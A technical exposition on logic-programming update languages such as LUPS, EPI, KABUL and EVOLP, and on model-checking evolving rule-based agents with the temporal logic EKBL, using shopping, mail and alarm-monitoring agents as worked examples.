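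Writing a policy as a mathematical function gets unwieldy, and several groups designed languages for the purpose. The first was LUPS, which Alferes, Pereira and colleagues (2002), in *LUPS*, set out in full. It has four basic commands:

- `assert` adds a rule, which stays until something overrides it.
- `retract` removes a rule.
- `always` is a standing order to add a rule whenever a condition holds.
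- `cancel` ends a standing order, but rules that the agent has already added remain.

Variants of the first three, such as `assert_event`, affect only the next state. Each command can have a condition, as in this statement:

always (evacuate ← smoke) when occupied

From then on, whenever the agent believes occupied, it updates its knowledge base with the rule evacuate ← smoke.

It makes a difference whether a condition follows `when` or stands in the body of the rule. Suppose the manager wants the agent to trust a patrol only if there is no alarm, and sends

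assert (safe ← patrol) when not alarm

The agent tests the condition once, when the command arrives. If there is no alarm then, it adds the rule permanently. After later reports of alarm and patrol, it believes both safe and alarm. The manager should have sent assert (safe ← patrol, not alarm), which makes the agent test the condition every time it applies the rule.

In LUPS, commands arrive as events, so the policy function only selects the commands whose conditions the agent believes. Verifying such an agent requires an event class that includes every command anyone might send.

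Eiter, Fink and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework for Declarative Update Specifications in Logic Programs*, extended LUPS to a language called EPI. In EPI the designer writes the policy as a set of statements, and events can consist of ordinary rules. A statement's condition can refer to the content of the event, to the agent's beliefs, and to other commands that the policy issues at the same step. In simplified notation, the shopping agent's second clause becomes two statements:

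assert(sale(S) ← date(T)) if the event contains sale(S) ← date(T), the agent believes date(T′), and T ≥ T′

assert(track(S, T)) if assert(sale(S) ← date(T))

The second statement depends on the first, so the agent adds a note exactly when it accepts an announcement. If the designer later tightens the test for announcements, the stricter test automatically applies to the notes too. EPI also has a command `ignore` for information that the agent should disregard. The statements themselves form a logic program, which the agent evaluates to obtain its commands.

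An EPI policy stays the same for as long as the agent runs. In his doctoral thesis of 2002, João Leite introduced KABUL, a language in which events can change the policy too. A statement can then have another statement as its argument. Again in simplified notation:

assert [ignore(alarm(D)) if the event contains alarm(D)] if the event contains broken(D)

Once a technician reports that detector D is broken, the policy has a new statement, and the agent ignores alarms from D. A designer could get this behaviour from EPI by storing broken(D) as a fact and adding it to the condition of an `ignore` statement, but would have to think of broken detectors in advance. With KABUL, someone can send the agent a policy statement that nobody had thought of when the agent started.

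### Rules that assert rules

In *Evolving Logic Programs*, Alferes, Brogi and colleagues argue that each keyword in LUPS and EPI fixes one way of adding rules, so designers will always need another keyword for a behaviour no one foresaw. Their language, EVOLP, instead has a single new predicate, `assert`, whose argument is a complete rule. If `assert(R)` is true at one step, the rule R joins the program at the next. Since R may itself contain `assert`, an added rule can add further rules.

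An evolution of a program P is a sequence of sets of atoms I₁, …, Iₙ, one for each step. The first program P₁ is P, and each later program Pᵢ contains every rule R for which assert(R) is in Iᵢ₋₁. Each Iᵢ must give a dynamic stable model of the sequence (P₁, …, Pᵢ), with the rules of the event at step i added to Pᵢ for that step only.

Alferes and colleagues illustrate this with a program that changes without any outside events:

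a ←

assert(b ← a) ← not c

assert(not a ←) ← b

c ← assert(not a ←)

| Step | What joins the program | Atoms that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the four rules | a, assert(b ← a) |
| 2 | b ← a | a, b, c, assert(not a ←) |
| 3 | not a ← | assert(b ← a) |

At step 1 no rule yields b, so the third and fourth rules do not apply. Hence c is false, and the second rule asserts b ← a. At step 2 this new rule yields b, which makes the third rule assert the retraction of a. The fourth rule has `assert` in its body, so it applies one step before the retraction takes effect. It makes c true, which stops the second rule from applying. At step 3 the new fact not a rejects the old fact a. b and c become false too, and the second rule applies again. It keeps adding b ← a, but without a this has no effect, so the true atoms stay the same at every later step.

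An outside event lasts only one step, but a rule it asserts stays in the program. Alferes, Brogi and colleagues show this with a similar program in *An Evolvable Rule-Based E-mail Agent*. A fact e that arrives at step 2 is no longer true at step 3. An event assert(d ← a) at step 1 also lasts one step, but it adds the rule d ← a to the program from step 2 onward.

If an agent that controls a lift has the rule request(F) ← push(F), it knows of a request for floor F only while someone is pressing the button. With assert(request(F)) ← push(F), it remembers the request until another rule removes it.

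Nested assertions can describe a procedure with several stages. Alferes and colleagues use the example of a bill r that becomes law only after parliament has voted for it and the president has approved it. The event that proposes the bill is

assert(assert(assert(r) ← approved(r)) ← voted(r))

This puts the outer rule into the program. The vote then adds the rule assert(r) ← approved(r), and a later approval adds r. If the vote and the approval arrive in the same event, the bill does not become law, because the rule that responds to approval is added to the program only at the next step, when the approval is already gone.

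In EVOLP the update policy is part of the knowledge base, so newer rules can override it in the same way as any other rule. Suppose the lift's buttons start to stick. The event

assert(not assert(request(F)) ← stuck(F))

adds a rule that rejects the earlier one about requests whenever button F is stuck. The agent then stops recording requests from that button, and it needs no separate language for changing its policy.

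Alferes, Brogi and colleagues, in *An Evolving Agent with EVOLP*, describe an e-mail agent that a user reprograms while it runs. At first the agent stores every message in the inbox. The user then asserts two rules, one to delete spam on arrival and one that counts any message with "credit" in the subject as spam. The agent later deletes a message from the user's accountant with the subject "credit". After another message from the accountant, the user notices and asserts a third rule, which exempts the accountant. This rule overrides the second for the accountant's messages, so the user doesn't have to find or edit the earlier rule.

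But the agent does not get the deleted message back, because it never stored the message, and the event that contained it has passed. In the earlier television example, the agent had only rejected a fact, and it recovered the fact when the reason for rejecting it disappeared. A wrong decision about what to store may therefore be permanent, even though a wrong rule in the knowledge base can be overridden later.

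### When there are several answer sets

A policy that consults the agent's beliefs needs a convention for programs with more than one answer set. Consider again the rules p ← not q and q ← not p, and suppose the agent should add x when p holds and y when q holds. According to Alferes and colleagues, the languages handle such cases in three ways:

- In LUPS as first defined, the agent tests conditions against the union of the answer sets. Both p and q count as true, so it adds both x and y, even though p and q never hold together.
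- In EPI and in LUPS*, Leite's revised version of LUPS, it tests them against the intersection, and adds neither.
- In EVOLP the evolution splits into two branches. The agent adds x in one and y in the other.

Branching is useful when the agent is unsure what happened. Alferes and colleagues let the lift agent receive a signal that may or may not mean the lift has reached the next floor, which results in two evolutions. The lift is heading for the third floor in both, so the agent can rely on that, but it does not know whether the lift is at the third or fourth floor, or whether the door is open.

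EVOLP and evolution frames also differ in what happens after a contradiction. If an EVOLP program has no stable model at some step, its evolution ends there. In an evolution frame, a contradiction makes the agent believe everything, but it continues to receive events, as the shopping agent did.

### Fixed policies and policies that change

LUPS, LUPS* and EPI all fit into an evolution frame. The frame can handle standing orders, such as an `always` command from a hundred events ago that still matters, because the realization assignment takes the entire knowledge state as input and can look up the command. Eiter and colleagues add that an agent can instead store its standing orders in the knowledge base. An EPI policy then needs only `assert` and `retract`, and the realization depends only on the event and the agent's beliefs before it.

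EVOLP does not fit as it stands, because its evolutions branch and a policy must return a single set of commands. Its designers note that testing conditions against the intersection of the stable models would easily remove the branching. A fixed policy is then enough, because everything that changes is in the knowledge base. At each step, the policy inserts every rule R for which the agent believes assert(R), and adds the rules of the current event for one step. If the program has no variables and the event class is finite, the agent can add only finitely many different rules, since each must already occur inside an `assert`. With variables, the number can be infinite. For example, the e-mail agent keeps time with the rule assert(time(T+1)) ← time(T), which produces a new fact at every step.

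Eiter and colleagues also mention a model by Wooldridge that evolution frames cannot capture. In that model, an agent's behavior depends on the whole history of events and actions, but a knowledge state in an evolution frame records only the events.

KABUL is the language that conflicts most directly with a fixed policy. Eiter and colleagues acknowledge that their frames do not model it, because the policy Π is the same function at all times. They write that extending the frames to let the policy, and possibly other parts, vary with time "seems not difficult to accomplish", but they do not do it. Their definition supports this, because Π already takes the whole knowledge state as an argument. One fixed function could therefore go through all past events, work out which policy statements are now in force, and apply them. The events would have to contain policy statements as well as rules,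 but events in the frame for LUPS already consist of commands.

Verifying the agent must also account for changes to its policy. Suppose the monitoring agent initially refuses rules, but the event class includes a statement that changes its policy to accept them from then on. Then four events are enough to make it believe both safe and alarm: that statement, the manager's rule at some point after it, and reports of alarm and patrol at any time.

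## How are undesired states and goals written down, and what does a verdict say?

An evolution frame determines what the agent believes after every possible series of events. To verify the agent, its designer needs a language for stating requirements about all those series. Eiter and colleagues based theirs, EKBL (Evolving Knowledge Base Logic), on computation tree logic, but used rules as its basic statements, or atoms. An atom is true in a knowledge state if the agent believes the rule there.

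### Formulas about beliefs

EKBL formulas are either state formulas, which are true or false in a knowledge state, or evolution formulas, which are true or false on a path p₀, p₁, p₂, … of knowledge states.

- Every rule is a state formula.
- If φ and ψ are state formulas, so are φ ∧ ψ and ∼φ, while Xφ and φ U ψ are evolution formulas.
- If α is an evolution formula, then Aα and Eα are state formulas.

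For a fixed evolution frame, s ⊨ φ means that φ is true in the knowledge state s, and p ⊨ α means that α is true on the path p:

- s ⊨ r if and only if r ∈ Bel(s), for every rule r.
- s ⊨ φ ∧ ψ if and only if s ⊨ φ and s ⊨ ψ.
- s ⊨ ∼φ if and only if s ⊨ φ is false.
- s ⊨ Aα if and only if p ⊨ α for every path p that starts at s; for Eα, one such path is enough.
- p ⊨ Xφ if and only if p₁ ⊨ φ.
- p ⊨ φ U ψ if and only if pᵢ ⊨ ψ for some i ≥ 0, and pⱼ ⊨ φ for all j < i.

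The other operators are abbreviations. Fφ ("eventually φ") stands for ⊤ U φ, where ⊤ is any tautology. Since i can be 0, "eventually" includes the present moment. AGφ stands for ∼E(⊤ U ∼φ), and φ → ψ stands for ∼(φ ∧ ∼ψ). A formula with variables stands for the conjunction of all its instances, and there must be finitely many of them.

Believing a rule is stronger than satisfying the matching implication. For example, the program p ← not q, q ← not p has the answer sets {p} and {q}. The agent doesn't believe q, so the implication q → p is true. But the agent doesn't believe the rule p ← q, because that rule is false in the answer set {q}.

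### Not believed, ruled out, believed false

EKBL can express the absence of an undesired b in three ways. ∼b means the agent does not believe b, and ¬b means it believes b is false. The third way is the constraint ← b, a rule without a head. An answer set satisfies ← b if it does not contain b, so the agent believes ← b if none of its answer sets contain b.

| Program | Answer sets | ∼b (not believed) | ← b (ruled out) | ¬b (believed false) |
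|---|---|---|---|---|
| no rules | ∅ | true | true | false |
| ¬b | {¬b} | true | true | true |
| b ← not c, c ← not b | {b} and {c} | true | false | false |
| b | {b} | false | false | false |
| b, ¬b | none | false | true | true |

A monitoring agent with a dead detector matches the first row for alarm. It satisfies ∼alarm without evidence that there is no alarm. In the third row, the agent does not believe b but considers it possible. If even considering b possible is too dangerous, the designer should require AG(∼b ∧ (← b)). The ∼b is still necessary because the agent in the last row believes everything, so it satisfies ← b while also believing b.

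Eiter and colleagues originally used ¬ for both negations, writing avoidance as AG ¬b, and introduced ∼ in a later version. The two negations are easy to confuse. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) proposes to check that an agent never believes that something bad happens, which corresponds to AG ∼bad in EKBL. But the formula it gives, □B ¬bad, literally means that the agent always believes that nothing bad happens, which is AG ¬bad. An agent without information satisfies only AG ∼bad.

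### Common requirements

Most requirements have one of these forms:

| Requirement | Formula | What settles the question |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | AG ∼b | a finite series of events after which the agent believes b refutes it |
| Reachability | EF g | a finite series of events after which the agent believes g proves it |
| Goal | AF g | an endless series of events during which the agent never believes g refutes it |
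| Response | AG(request → AF reply) | a finite series that leads to a request, then an endless one without a reply, refutes it |
| Recoverability | AG EF g | a finite series after which no further events can lead to g refutes it |

Checking whether the agent always avoids b also settles whether it can reach b, since AG ∼b is true exactly when EF b is false. A goal property is much stronger than reachability, because EF g only means that the environment can bring the agent to g.

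Eiter and colleagues give AG(message_to(tom) → AF sent_message_to(tom)) as an example of a response formula, which means that whenever the agent believes it should send Tom a message, it will at some point believe it has sent one. Because AF ("eventually") includes the present, if the agent keeps sent_message_to(tom) after the first message, that old record immediately satisfies the formula for every later request. The designer can avoid this by numbering the messages or by having the policy delete the record when a new request comes in.

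### Checking the shopping agent

Eiter and colleagues state two properties of the shopping agent, which by default queries every shop that has a sale and whose site is up:

AG((date(T) ∧ date(T′)) → T = T′)

AG((up(S) ∧ sale(S)) → site_queried)

The date property requires that the agent never believe two dates at once. The query property requires a query whenever a shop is up and has a sale. Both properties hold for the initial knowledge base if the agent uses EPI, where newer facts override older ones.

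The date property follows by induction on the events. The agent starts with date(0) only. No rule has a date in its head, so the agent's dates change only when the policy inserts or deletes one. An event contains at most one date, and the policy deletes the old date whenever it inserts a different one, so the agent believes exactly one date after every event.

For the query property, suppose the agent believes up(S) and sale(S). Its query rule then yields query(S) unless the agent can derive ¬query(S). It cannot, because no initial rule or event has ¬query(S) as a head. For the same reason, no newer rule can reject the query rule. So query(S) holds, and site_queried follows.

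If the event class also lets a shop ask the agent not to query it, by sending ¬query(s), the verdict stays the same under the original policy, because that policy has no clause that inserts such a fact. If the designer extends the policy to accept these requests, while keeping the agent's initial rules the same, two successive events refute the query property: first {up(books), sale(books) ← date(1)}, then {date(1), ¬query(books)}. The agent now believes up(books) and sale(books), but it queries no site and concludes notify.

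Here the agent behaves sensibly, and the requirement is what needs correcting. The formula

AG((up(S) ∧ sale(S) ∧ ∼¬query(S)) → site_queried)

is true for the larger event class as well. The original formula also has a gap, because site_queried does not say which site. If a second shop had been up with a sale, the agent would have queried that one, and the formula would have been true without any query to the bookshop. A designer who cares about each shop should replace site_queried with query(S).

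### Checking the mail agent

The other example of Eiter and colleagues is an agent that sorts a user's mail. It starts with eight rules:

type(M, private) ← from(M, tom)

type(M, business) ← subject(M, project)

type(M, other) ← not type(M, private), not type(M, business), msg(M)

trash(M) ← remove(M), not save(M)

remove(M) ← date(M, T), today(T′), not save(M), T′ > T + 30

found(M) ← search(T), type(M, T), not trash(M)

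success ← found(M)

failure ← search(T), not success

Events contain the sender, subject and date of messages, the current date, and the user's instructions: save(m), remove(m), search(t) for a message type t, and empty_trash. The policy inserts everything in the event, along with msg(m) for each new message m. It also makes these deletions:

- When a new date arrives, it deletes the old one.
- When remove(m) arrives for a message that the agent does not believe saved, it deletes the sender, subject and date of m.
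- When empty_trash arrives, it deletes trash(m), msg(m) and the type of every message in the trash.
- At every event, it deletes the previous search and its results, and any earlier empty_trash.

The first property is again that the agent never believes two current dates, and it is true for the same reason as before. An agent that loses track of the date would also satisfy it. In the 2001 version, the policy of Eiter and colleagues deleted the old date even if the new one was the same. Under the simple realization ρ±, which applies deletions last, an agent that hears the same date twice is then left with no date.

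According to the second property, every message keeps the type it was first given:

AG(type(M, T) → ∼EF(type(M, T′) ∧ T ≠ T′))

This is false, because if Tom writes about a project, the first two rules both apply and the message is private and business at once. Since EF includes the present, a single event is enough to refute the property.

Adding not type(M, private) to the second rule would remove this counterexample, but the property would still fail. Suppose Tom sends a message about something else, and the user then removes it. The policy deletes from(m, tom) but keeps msg(m), so the third rule now yields type(m, other), and the message's type changes from private to other. The designer could have the policy delete msg(m) as well, but would still need an event class in which no later event gives an old message a new sender or subject.

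The third property is that a message does not go to the trash before the user or the agent has decided what to do with it:

AG((msg(m) ∧ AF(remove(m) ∨ save(m))) → A(∼trash(m) U (remove(m) ∨ save(m))))

It is true because the only rule for trash(m) has remove(m) in its body, so the agent cannot believe trash(m) before it believes remove(m).

But the formula imposes nothing on a message m that still awaits a decision. The user may send searches forever without deciding about m, so the premise AF(remove(m) ∨ save(m)) is false unless the agent already believes remove(m) or save(m). If it does, the "until" formula is true immediately. The 2001 version, which lacked this premise, is false by the definition of "until" because the decision may never come, although Eiter and colleagues reported it as true.

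The intended requirement can be written more simply as AG(trash(m) → (remove(m) ∨ save(m))). This formula does not depend on whether a decision is ever made, so it also covers undecided messages. It is true for the same reason as the third property.

A further check reveals a fault that the three properties miss. The property AG(empty_trash → ∼trash(m)), meaning that nothing is in the trash just after the user empties it, should hold but is false under ρ±. The policy deletes trash(m), but remove(m) stays in the program and the agent derives trash(m) from it, so the agent still believes that m is in the trash.

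### When the agent believes everything

An agent whose program has no answer set believes every rule, including b, so a requirement to avoid b fails. A goal succeeds, but only because the agent believes everything.

Suppose the monitoring agent has the additional rule fault ← alarm, not fault, and its event class contains only {alarm}. The first event leaves the program without an answer set. AF evacuated is then true, although the agent has no rule about evacuation. The remedy is to require

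AF(g ∧ ∼¬g)

An agent with at least one answer set cannot believe both g and ¬g, because no answer set contains both. An agent without answer sets believes both. The extra condition ∼¬g therefore excludes exactly the states where the agent has no answer sets, which makes the evacuation goal correctly false.

This version allows the agent to collapse and recover before it reaches the goal. To exclude that too, the designer can add AG ∼(a ∧ ¬a) for any one atom a. The addition is unnecessary if some avoidance property AG ∼b is known to be true for the same agent and events, because an agent that never believes b never believes everything.

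The shopping agent shows both effects in the same state. Under ρ±, the events {up(books)} and {¬up(books)} leave it with a contradictory program. It then believes both date(0) and date(1), so the date property is false, but it also believes site_queried, so the query property remains true. EPI avoids the contradiction here, but not when a single event contains both facts, because a rule can only reject rules from earlier programs. The published verdicts therefore also require that no event in the class contradicts itself.

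### When the agent is misinformed

EKBL formulas can refer to an event only through what the agent comes to believe. For the mail agent, AG(search(T) → (success ∨ failure)) is true even though a search can go unanswered. If the user sends the same search twice in a row, then at the second event the policy inserts the new search and deletes the old one, which is the same fact. Under ρ±, the agent ends up with no search and gives no answer. The formula is still true because the agent does not believe that there was a search.

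The same limitation applies to the world outside the agent. If a fire breaks out near a dead detector, the monitoring agent still believes safe and does not believe alarm, so it satisfies AG ∼(safe ∧ alarm) throughout the fire. A guard who reports ¬alarm by mistake can have the same effect, because the report changes only the agent's beliefs.

We can conclude that the agent never believes safe during a fire only if we assume that it believes alarm whenever there is a fire. The verified property then implies that it does not believe safe. If detection can take up to three events, the agent may still believe safe until it detects the fire.

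Goals need an assumption in the opposite direction. If AF sprinklers_on is true, the agent will eventually believe that the sprinklers are on, but they will actually be on only if the agent never believes this falsely. A fire detector that sounds all the time meets the assumption for undesired states, because it never misses a fire, but not the one for goals, because it also reports fires that don't exist. Engineers who test the sensors should therefore look for missed detections when the requirement is to avoid something, and for false reports when it is to achieve something.

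The method in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* deliberately verifies only the agent's choices given its beliefs, and relies on a separate analysis of the control system for what the agent's actions do in the world. An example in *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2023) shows how much depends on that separate analysis. In it, a system trusts its sensors, chooses rationally, and for that reason makes the worst possible decisions, while a simpler system that follows fixed rules does better in the same situation.

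### When the needed event never comes

An agent with correct beliefs can still fail to reach its goal if the environment may never produce the event it needs. For example, AF alarm is false for the monitoring agent because empty reports may arrive forever.

The definition of a path already assumes that the environment always supplies another event. Researchers on concurrent systems call this assumption progress. In an example from *Ensuring Liveness Properties of Distributed Systems* (2019), the goal is that someone eats a croissant, and this goal fails if the system may stay in its initial state forever. *Ensuring Liveness Properties of Distributed Systems (A Research Agenda)* (2017) points out that temporal logics such as computation tree logic have progress built in, and EKBL inherits it. But an empty report also counts as an event, so progress does not help guarantee the alarm.

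Fairness assumptions are stronger. *Enabling Preserving Bisimulation Equivalence* (2021) describes the two most popular ones for program instructions. Under weak fairness, the system eventually executes any instruction that remains possible from some point on. Under strong fairness, it also eventually executes any instruction that is possible infinitely often, even with interruptions. In an evolution frame, every event in the event class is possible at every step. If we treat events like instructions, both assumptions therefore imply that every event in the class arrives infinitely often. On all paths that meet this condition, the monitoring agent eventually believes alarm.

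This is too weak when the order of events matters. Suppose an agent opens a vault only if {confirm} arrives immediately after {request}. In the endless cycle {request}, ∅, {confirm}, every event arrives infinitely often, but the vault stays closed. A stronger assumption solves the problem: whenever a path visits a node of the transition graph infinitely often, every possible event arrives there infinitely often. If the graph is finite, then AF g is true on all such paths exactly when the ordinary EKBL formula

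∼E(∼g U ∼EF g)

is true. It says that the agent cannot get into a dead end, a state from which g is unreachable, before it has reached g. To see why this is enough, take a path that never reaches g. It visits some node infinitely often, and from there some series of events leads to g. By the assumption, the path takes the first step of that series infinitely often, then the second, and so on until it reaches g, which is a contradiction.

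The formula separates failures caused by the environment from those caused by the agent's own design. Take a mail agent that handles a single message m and whose goal is success. If the event class does not include save(m), an early remove(m) puts the message in the trash permanently, because the policy never deletes remove(m). No later search can then succeed under any fairness assumption. If the class includes save(m), the user can always rescue the message, supply its subject again and search for it, so the goal is true under the stronger fairness assumption.

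In general, a designer cannot write a fairness assumption into an EKBL formula as a premise. "If alarms arrive infinitely often, then g eventually holds" describes a single path, but EKBL requires A or E directly in front of every X or U. Clarke and colleagues therefore changed which paths the quantifiers range over. Another option is to use a more expressive logic. In *Progress, Justness and Fairness in Modal μ-Calculus Formulae*, Spronck, Luttik and Willemse (2024) provide templates that combine a wide range of goal-like properties with progress, fairness and related assumptions, and prove them correct. They consider writing such formulas by hand difficult and error-prone.

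The event class does not help either, because it lists which events may arrive but cannot restrict their order or frequency. Eiter and colleagues suggest studying regularities in the sequence of events, which they call "event patterns", but leave this to later work.

The assumption may not be realistic. *Progress, Justness and Fairness* (2018) says that "run-of-the-mill implementations tend not to be fair" and recommends justness, a weaker assumption that ordinary systems almost always meet. Roughly, justness means that a component that can act eventually does, unless another component prevents it. If a detector has sensed smoke and has its own line to the agent, justness guarantees that its report gets through, however many empty reports the guard sends. If the guard and detector share one line, the guard may block the detector's report forever, even under justness.

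Justness also does not imply that there will ever be smoke. It can support the response property that the agent believes alarm after the detector senses smoke, but proving AF alarm requires the further assumption that the drill will take place.

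## How can an endless series of updates be checked in finite time?

A person had to find the arguments behind the verdicts on the shopping agent and the mail agent. A model checker works without such arguments, but it requires a finite graph. Here every event, even an empty one, leads to a new knowledge state, so the transition graph is a tree with infinitely long branches.

Merging knowledge states with the same beliefs and possible futures left two nodes for the monitoring agent with alarms and empty reports. Eiter and colleagues worked out when such merging is safe in general and looked for conditions that leave only finitely many nodes.

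### Knowledge states with the same future

Write s + E₁, …, Eⱼ for the knowledge state that results when the events E₁, …, Eⱼ arrive in state s. Two knowledge states s and s′ are k-equivalent if

Bel(s + E₁, …, Eⱼ) = Bel(s′ + E₁, …, Eⱼ)

for every j from 0 to k and all events E₁, …, Eⱼ in the event class. They are strongly equivalent if they are k-equivalent for every k.

States that are 0-equivalent have the same beliefs now, but that is not enough to merge them. For example, two agents that insert every event might start with the programs {p ←, q ←} and {p ← q, q ←}. Both believe p and q at first, but after the event {¬q} only the first still believes p. Their initial states are therefore 0-equivalent but not 1-equivalent.

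We merge strongly equivalent states by making one node for each equivalence class and labeling it with the beliefs its states share. We draw an arrow from one class to another if some event leads from a state in the first to a state in the second.

This preserves the truth of every EKBL formula. If s and s′ are strongly equivalent, then so are s + E and s′ + E for every event E, because any series of events that distinguished s + E from s′ + E would, with E added at the front, also distinguish s from s′. So for every path from s, applying the same events from s′ gives a path with the same beliefs at every step. The result follows by induction on the length of the formula. Rules, the atoms of EKBL, have the same truth value in both states because the beliefs are the same, and ∧ and ∼ preserve this agreement. For formulas that begin with the path quantifier A or E, each path from one state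 has a matching path from the other, with strongly equivalent states at every position, so Xφ and φ U ψ are true on both paths or on neither.

States that are k-equivalent are guaranteed to agree only on formulas without U in which the quantifiers A and E are nested at most k deep. For example, two 1-equivalent states must agree on EX alarm but may disagree on EX EX alarm. F and G are abbreviations that contain U, so this weaker guarantee does not cover avoidance and goal properties.

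Strong equivalence is slightly stricter than EKBL requires, because EKBL formulas cannot mention events. If two states are identical except that two events have swapped effects, they satisfy the same formulas but are not strongly equivalent.

### How far ahead to look

Strong equivalence concerns event series of every length, so nobody can test it directly from the definition. Eiter and colleagues prove that, for a finite event class, there are finitely many classes of strongly equivalent states exactly when two conditions hold:

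- the agent has only finitely many different belief sets;
- there is a number k such that any two k-equivalent states are strongly equivalent.

An agent with a finite vocabulary and no function symbols meets the first condition. The second condition is that looking ahead by a fixed amount reveals every difference.

We can represent the future of a state as a tree of depth k, with each node labelled by the beliefs there. If the event class EC contains at least two events, the tree has fewer than 2|EC|ᵏ nodes, so with d different belief sets there are fewer than d^(2|EC|ᵏ) ways to label it. Two states with the same labelled tree are strongly equivalent, so there are only finitely many classes, and the conditions are sufficient. Conversely, if there are only finitely many classes, some finite series of events separates each pair of them. We take the shortest such series for each pair, and the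 longest of these gives k.

The remaining step is to find k, which Eiter and colleagues approach through the belief operator. They call two update programs **P** and **P′** k-equivalent if the agent has the same beliefs after both whenever the same programs, up to k of them, follow. A belief operator is k-local if k-equivalent update programs are always strongly equivalent, and local if it is k-local for some k. Their central result is that update answer sets are 1-local, meaning that if some series of further programs can make the agent's beliefs differ between two update programs, a single program can too. Leite proved the same for dynamic stable models in his thesis. Because of 1-locality, testing strong equivalence is also no harder, in complexity terms, than testing a belief.

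The proof uses a property called strong noninterference, under which the order of rules matters only if they can conflict. If P₁ and P₂ are the last two programs of a sequence, we can move a set of rules from P₂ to P₁ without changing the agent's beliefs, as long as none of them has a head opposite to that of a rule in P₁ or in the rest of P₂.

Suppose **P** and **P′** agree after every single program but disagree after some pair Q₁, Q₂. Then some set S is an update answer set of one followed by Q₁, Q₂, but not of the other followed by the same pair.

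1. Delete from Q₁ and Q₂ every rule whose body is false in S and every rule that a newer one rejects. These rules neither support anything in S nor reject anything, so S still separates the two cases.
2. The bodies of all the remaining rules are true in S, and nothing rejects these rules. No two of them have opposite heads, since S would then contain a contradiction.
3. By strong noninterference, move everything left in Q₂ to Q₁. The last program is now empty and has no effect.

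A single program now separates **P** from **P′**, which contradicts the assumption. For a longer series, the same steps repeatedly combine the last two programs until only one is left.

Eiter and colleagues state that agents with EPI, LUPS or LUPS* policies have at most d^(2|EC|) classes of strongly equivalent states, the bound obtained by setting k = 1 in the count of trees. More generally, they conclude that the number of classes is finite whenever the event class is finite, the agent has finitely many belief sets, its belief operator is local and its compilation is incremental.

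### Two gaps between programs and events

Extending this general result from update programs to knowledge states requires care. Locality concerns all programs that might come next, but the agent receives only events from its event class, which may not include the program that exposes a difference.

Suppose the manager built the rule safe ← patrol into one monitoring agent before it started, while a second agent has only the original rule, safe ← not alarm. Both agents insert every event, and the possible events are {alarm} and {patrol}.

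| Events so far | Second agent believes | Agent with the manager's rule believes |
|---|---|---|
| none | safe | safe |
| {alarm} | alarm | alarm |
| {patrol} | patrol, safe | patrol, safe |
| {alarm}, {patrol} | alarm, patrol | alarm, patrol, safe |

It takes two events in sequence to separate the initial states, because the only program that would separate them in one step, {alarm, patrol}, is not in the event class. A designer who looked only one event ahead would merge the two states and give both the same verdict on AG ∼(safe ∧ alarm), although the formula is true for the second agent and false for the one with the manager's rule.

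The proof suggests that looking one event ahead is enough for agents that insert everything, provided that every set of rules drawn from two events, without opposite heads, is itself an event. The proof's third step combines rules from two events into one program, and this condition keeps the whole argument inside the event class. Here it would be enough to allow events that contain both facts or neither.

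The second gap is that the same event may have different effects in the two states. For example, suppose an agent starts without rules and receives only the empty event, and its policy inserts p at each prime-numbered event (the second, third, fifth and so on) and ¬p at all the others. Because the primes follow no repeating pattern, no two of this agent's states are strongly equivalent and the graph stays infinite. This happens even though the compilation is incremental and there are three belief sets, so by the count of trees there should be at most 3² = 9 classes. The general result therefore also requires that the policy not depend on an unlimited history.

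### Deleting what no longer matters

Another way to a finite graph is to simplify what the agent stores. Suppose the monitoring agent, which starts with KB = {safe ← not alarm}, has received alarm, ¬alarm, alarm and an empty report. Its update program is

(KB, {alarm}, {¬alarm}, {alarm}, ∅).

The empty program at the end does nothing. The first copy of alarm is also unnecessary, because the later copy does everything the earlier one could and takes precedence over more rules. Removing both leaves (KB, {¬alarm}, {alarm}).

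Eiter and colleagues call a belief operator contracting if the agent's beliefs never change when we drop an empty program from anywhere in the sequence or delete a rule that occurs again in a later program. Update answer sets and dynamic stable models both have this property. The version of dynamic stable models that handles strong negation by adding rules to every program lacks it, because even an empty report can end the agent's belief in an alarm.

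Repeating the deletions until none is possible gives the canonical form of the sequence. The order of deletion does not affect the result. The canonical form is also strongly equivalent to the original sequence. If the same programs are appended to both, the deletions that shortened the original are still possible, so the two longer sequences have the same canonical form and hence the same beliefs.

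A canonical sequence contains each rule at most once. If all the rules come from a finite set R₀ with n members, there are at most

2ⁿ⁻¹ · (n + 1)!

canonical sequences. The factorial counts the ways to put the n rules and an end marker in order, where rules after the marker are absent. The power of two counts the ways to divide the ordered rules into programs, since each rule after the first either joins the program before it or starts a new one.

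Having finitely many sequences is still not enough if the policy can count events, as the agent with the prime numbers does. Eiter and colleagues therefore limit what the agent may consult. Let α(s) stand for the last c events in s, or all of them if there are fewer. An evolution frame is c-bounded if there are functions f and g such that, for every state s, event E and set of commands A,

Π(s, E) = f(Bel(s), α(s), E)

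ρ(s, A) = g(Bel(s), α(s), A)

When c = 0, the agent uses only its current beliefs and the newest event. If the event class and R₀ are finite, the belief operator is contracting, and the frame is c-bounded, only finitely many classes remain.

The shopping agent meets the condition with c = 0 if there are finitely many shops and dates and its program stays consistent. Under ρ±, its next program depends on its current program, but the contents of the current program can be determined from the agent's beliefs. Dates and site reports are facts, and each sale announcement it stores has a note track(S, T). If the program becomes inconsistent, the agent believes every note, so its stored announcements can no longer be determined from its beliefs.

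The condition on ρ is strict because g has to produce the entire sequence of programs from the beliefs and a few recent events. An agent that appends every report to a growing sequence does not meet it. The idea still works for such an agent if the program it appends depends only on its beliefs, the last c events and the newest one. We then describe each state by its canonical sequence and its last c events. This pair determines the current beliefs and, with the next event, the next pair. There are finitely many pairs, so the graph is finite. Eiter and colleagues use the same representation in their complexity proofs.

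For an agent that inserts everything, the canonical sequence alone is enough. The graph can then be built mechanically:

1. Start a list with the canonical form of the initial knowledge base.
2. Take a sequence from the list, append each possible event in turn, and reduce each result to canonical form.
3. Draw an arrow to each result, and add to the list any result that has not appeared before.
4. Stop when every sequence on the list has been through step 2.

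The result may contain several nodes that are strongly equivalent. We can find them by grouping nodes with the same beliefs, then splitting a group whenever the same event leads two of its members to different groups. When no more groups can be split, each group is a class of strongly equivalent nodes.

### The alarm agent's graph

Suppose the monitoring agent inserts every event, and its event class consists of {alarm ←}, a detector's alarm, and {¬alarm ←}, a guard's all-clear. Only the latest copy of each report matters, so there are five canonical sequences.

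| Canonical sequence | Literals the agent believes | Node |
|---|---|---|
| (KB) | safe | start |
| (KB, {alarm}) | alarm | alerted |
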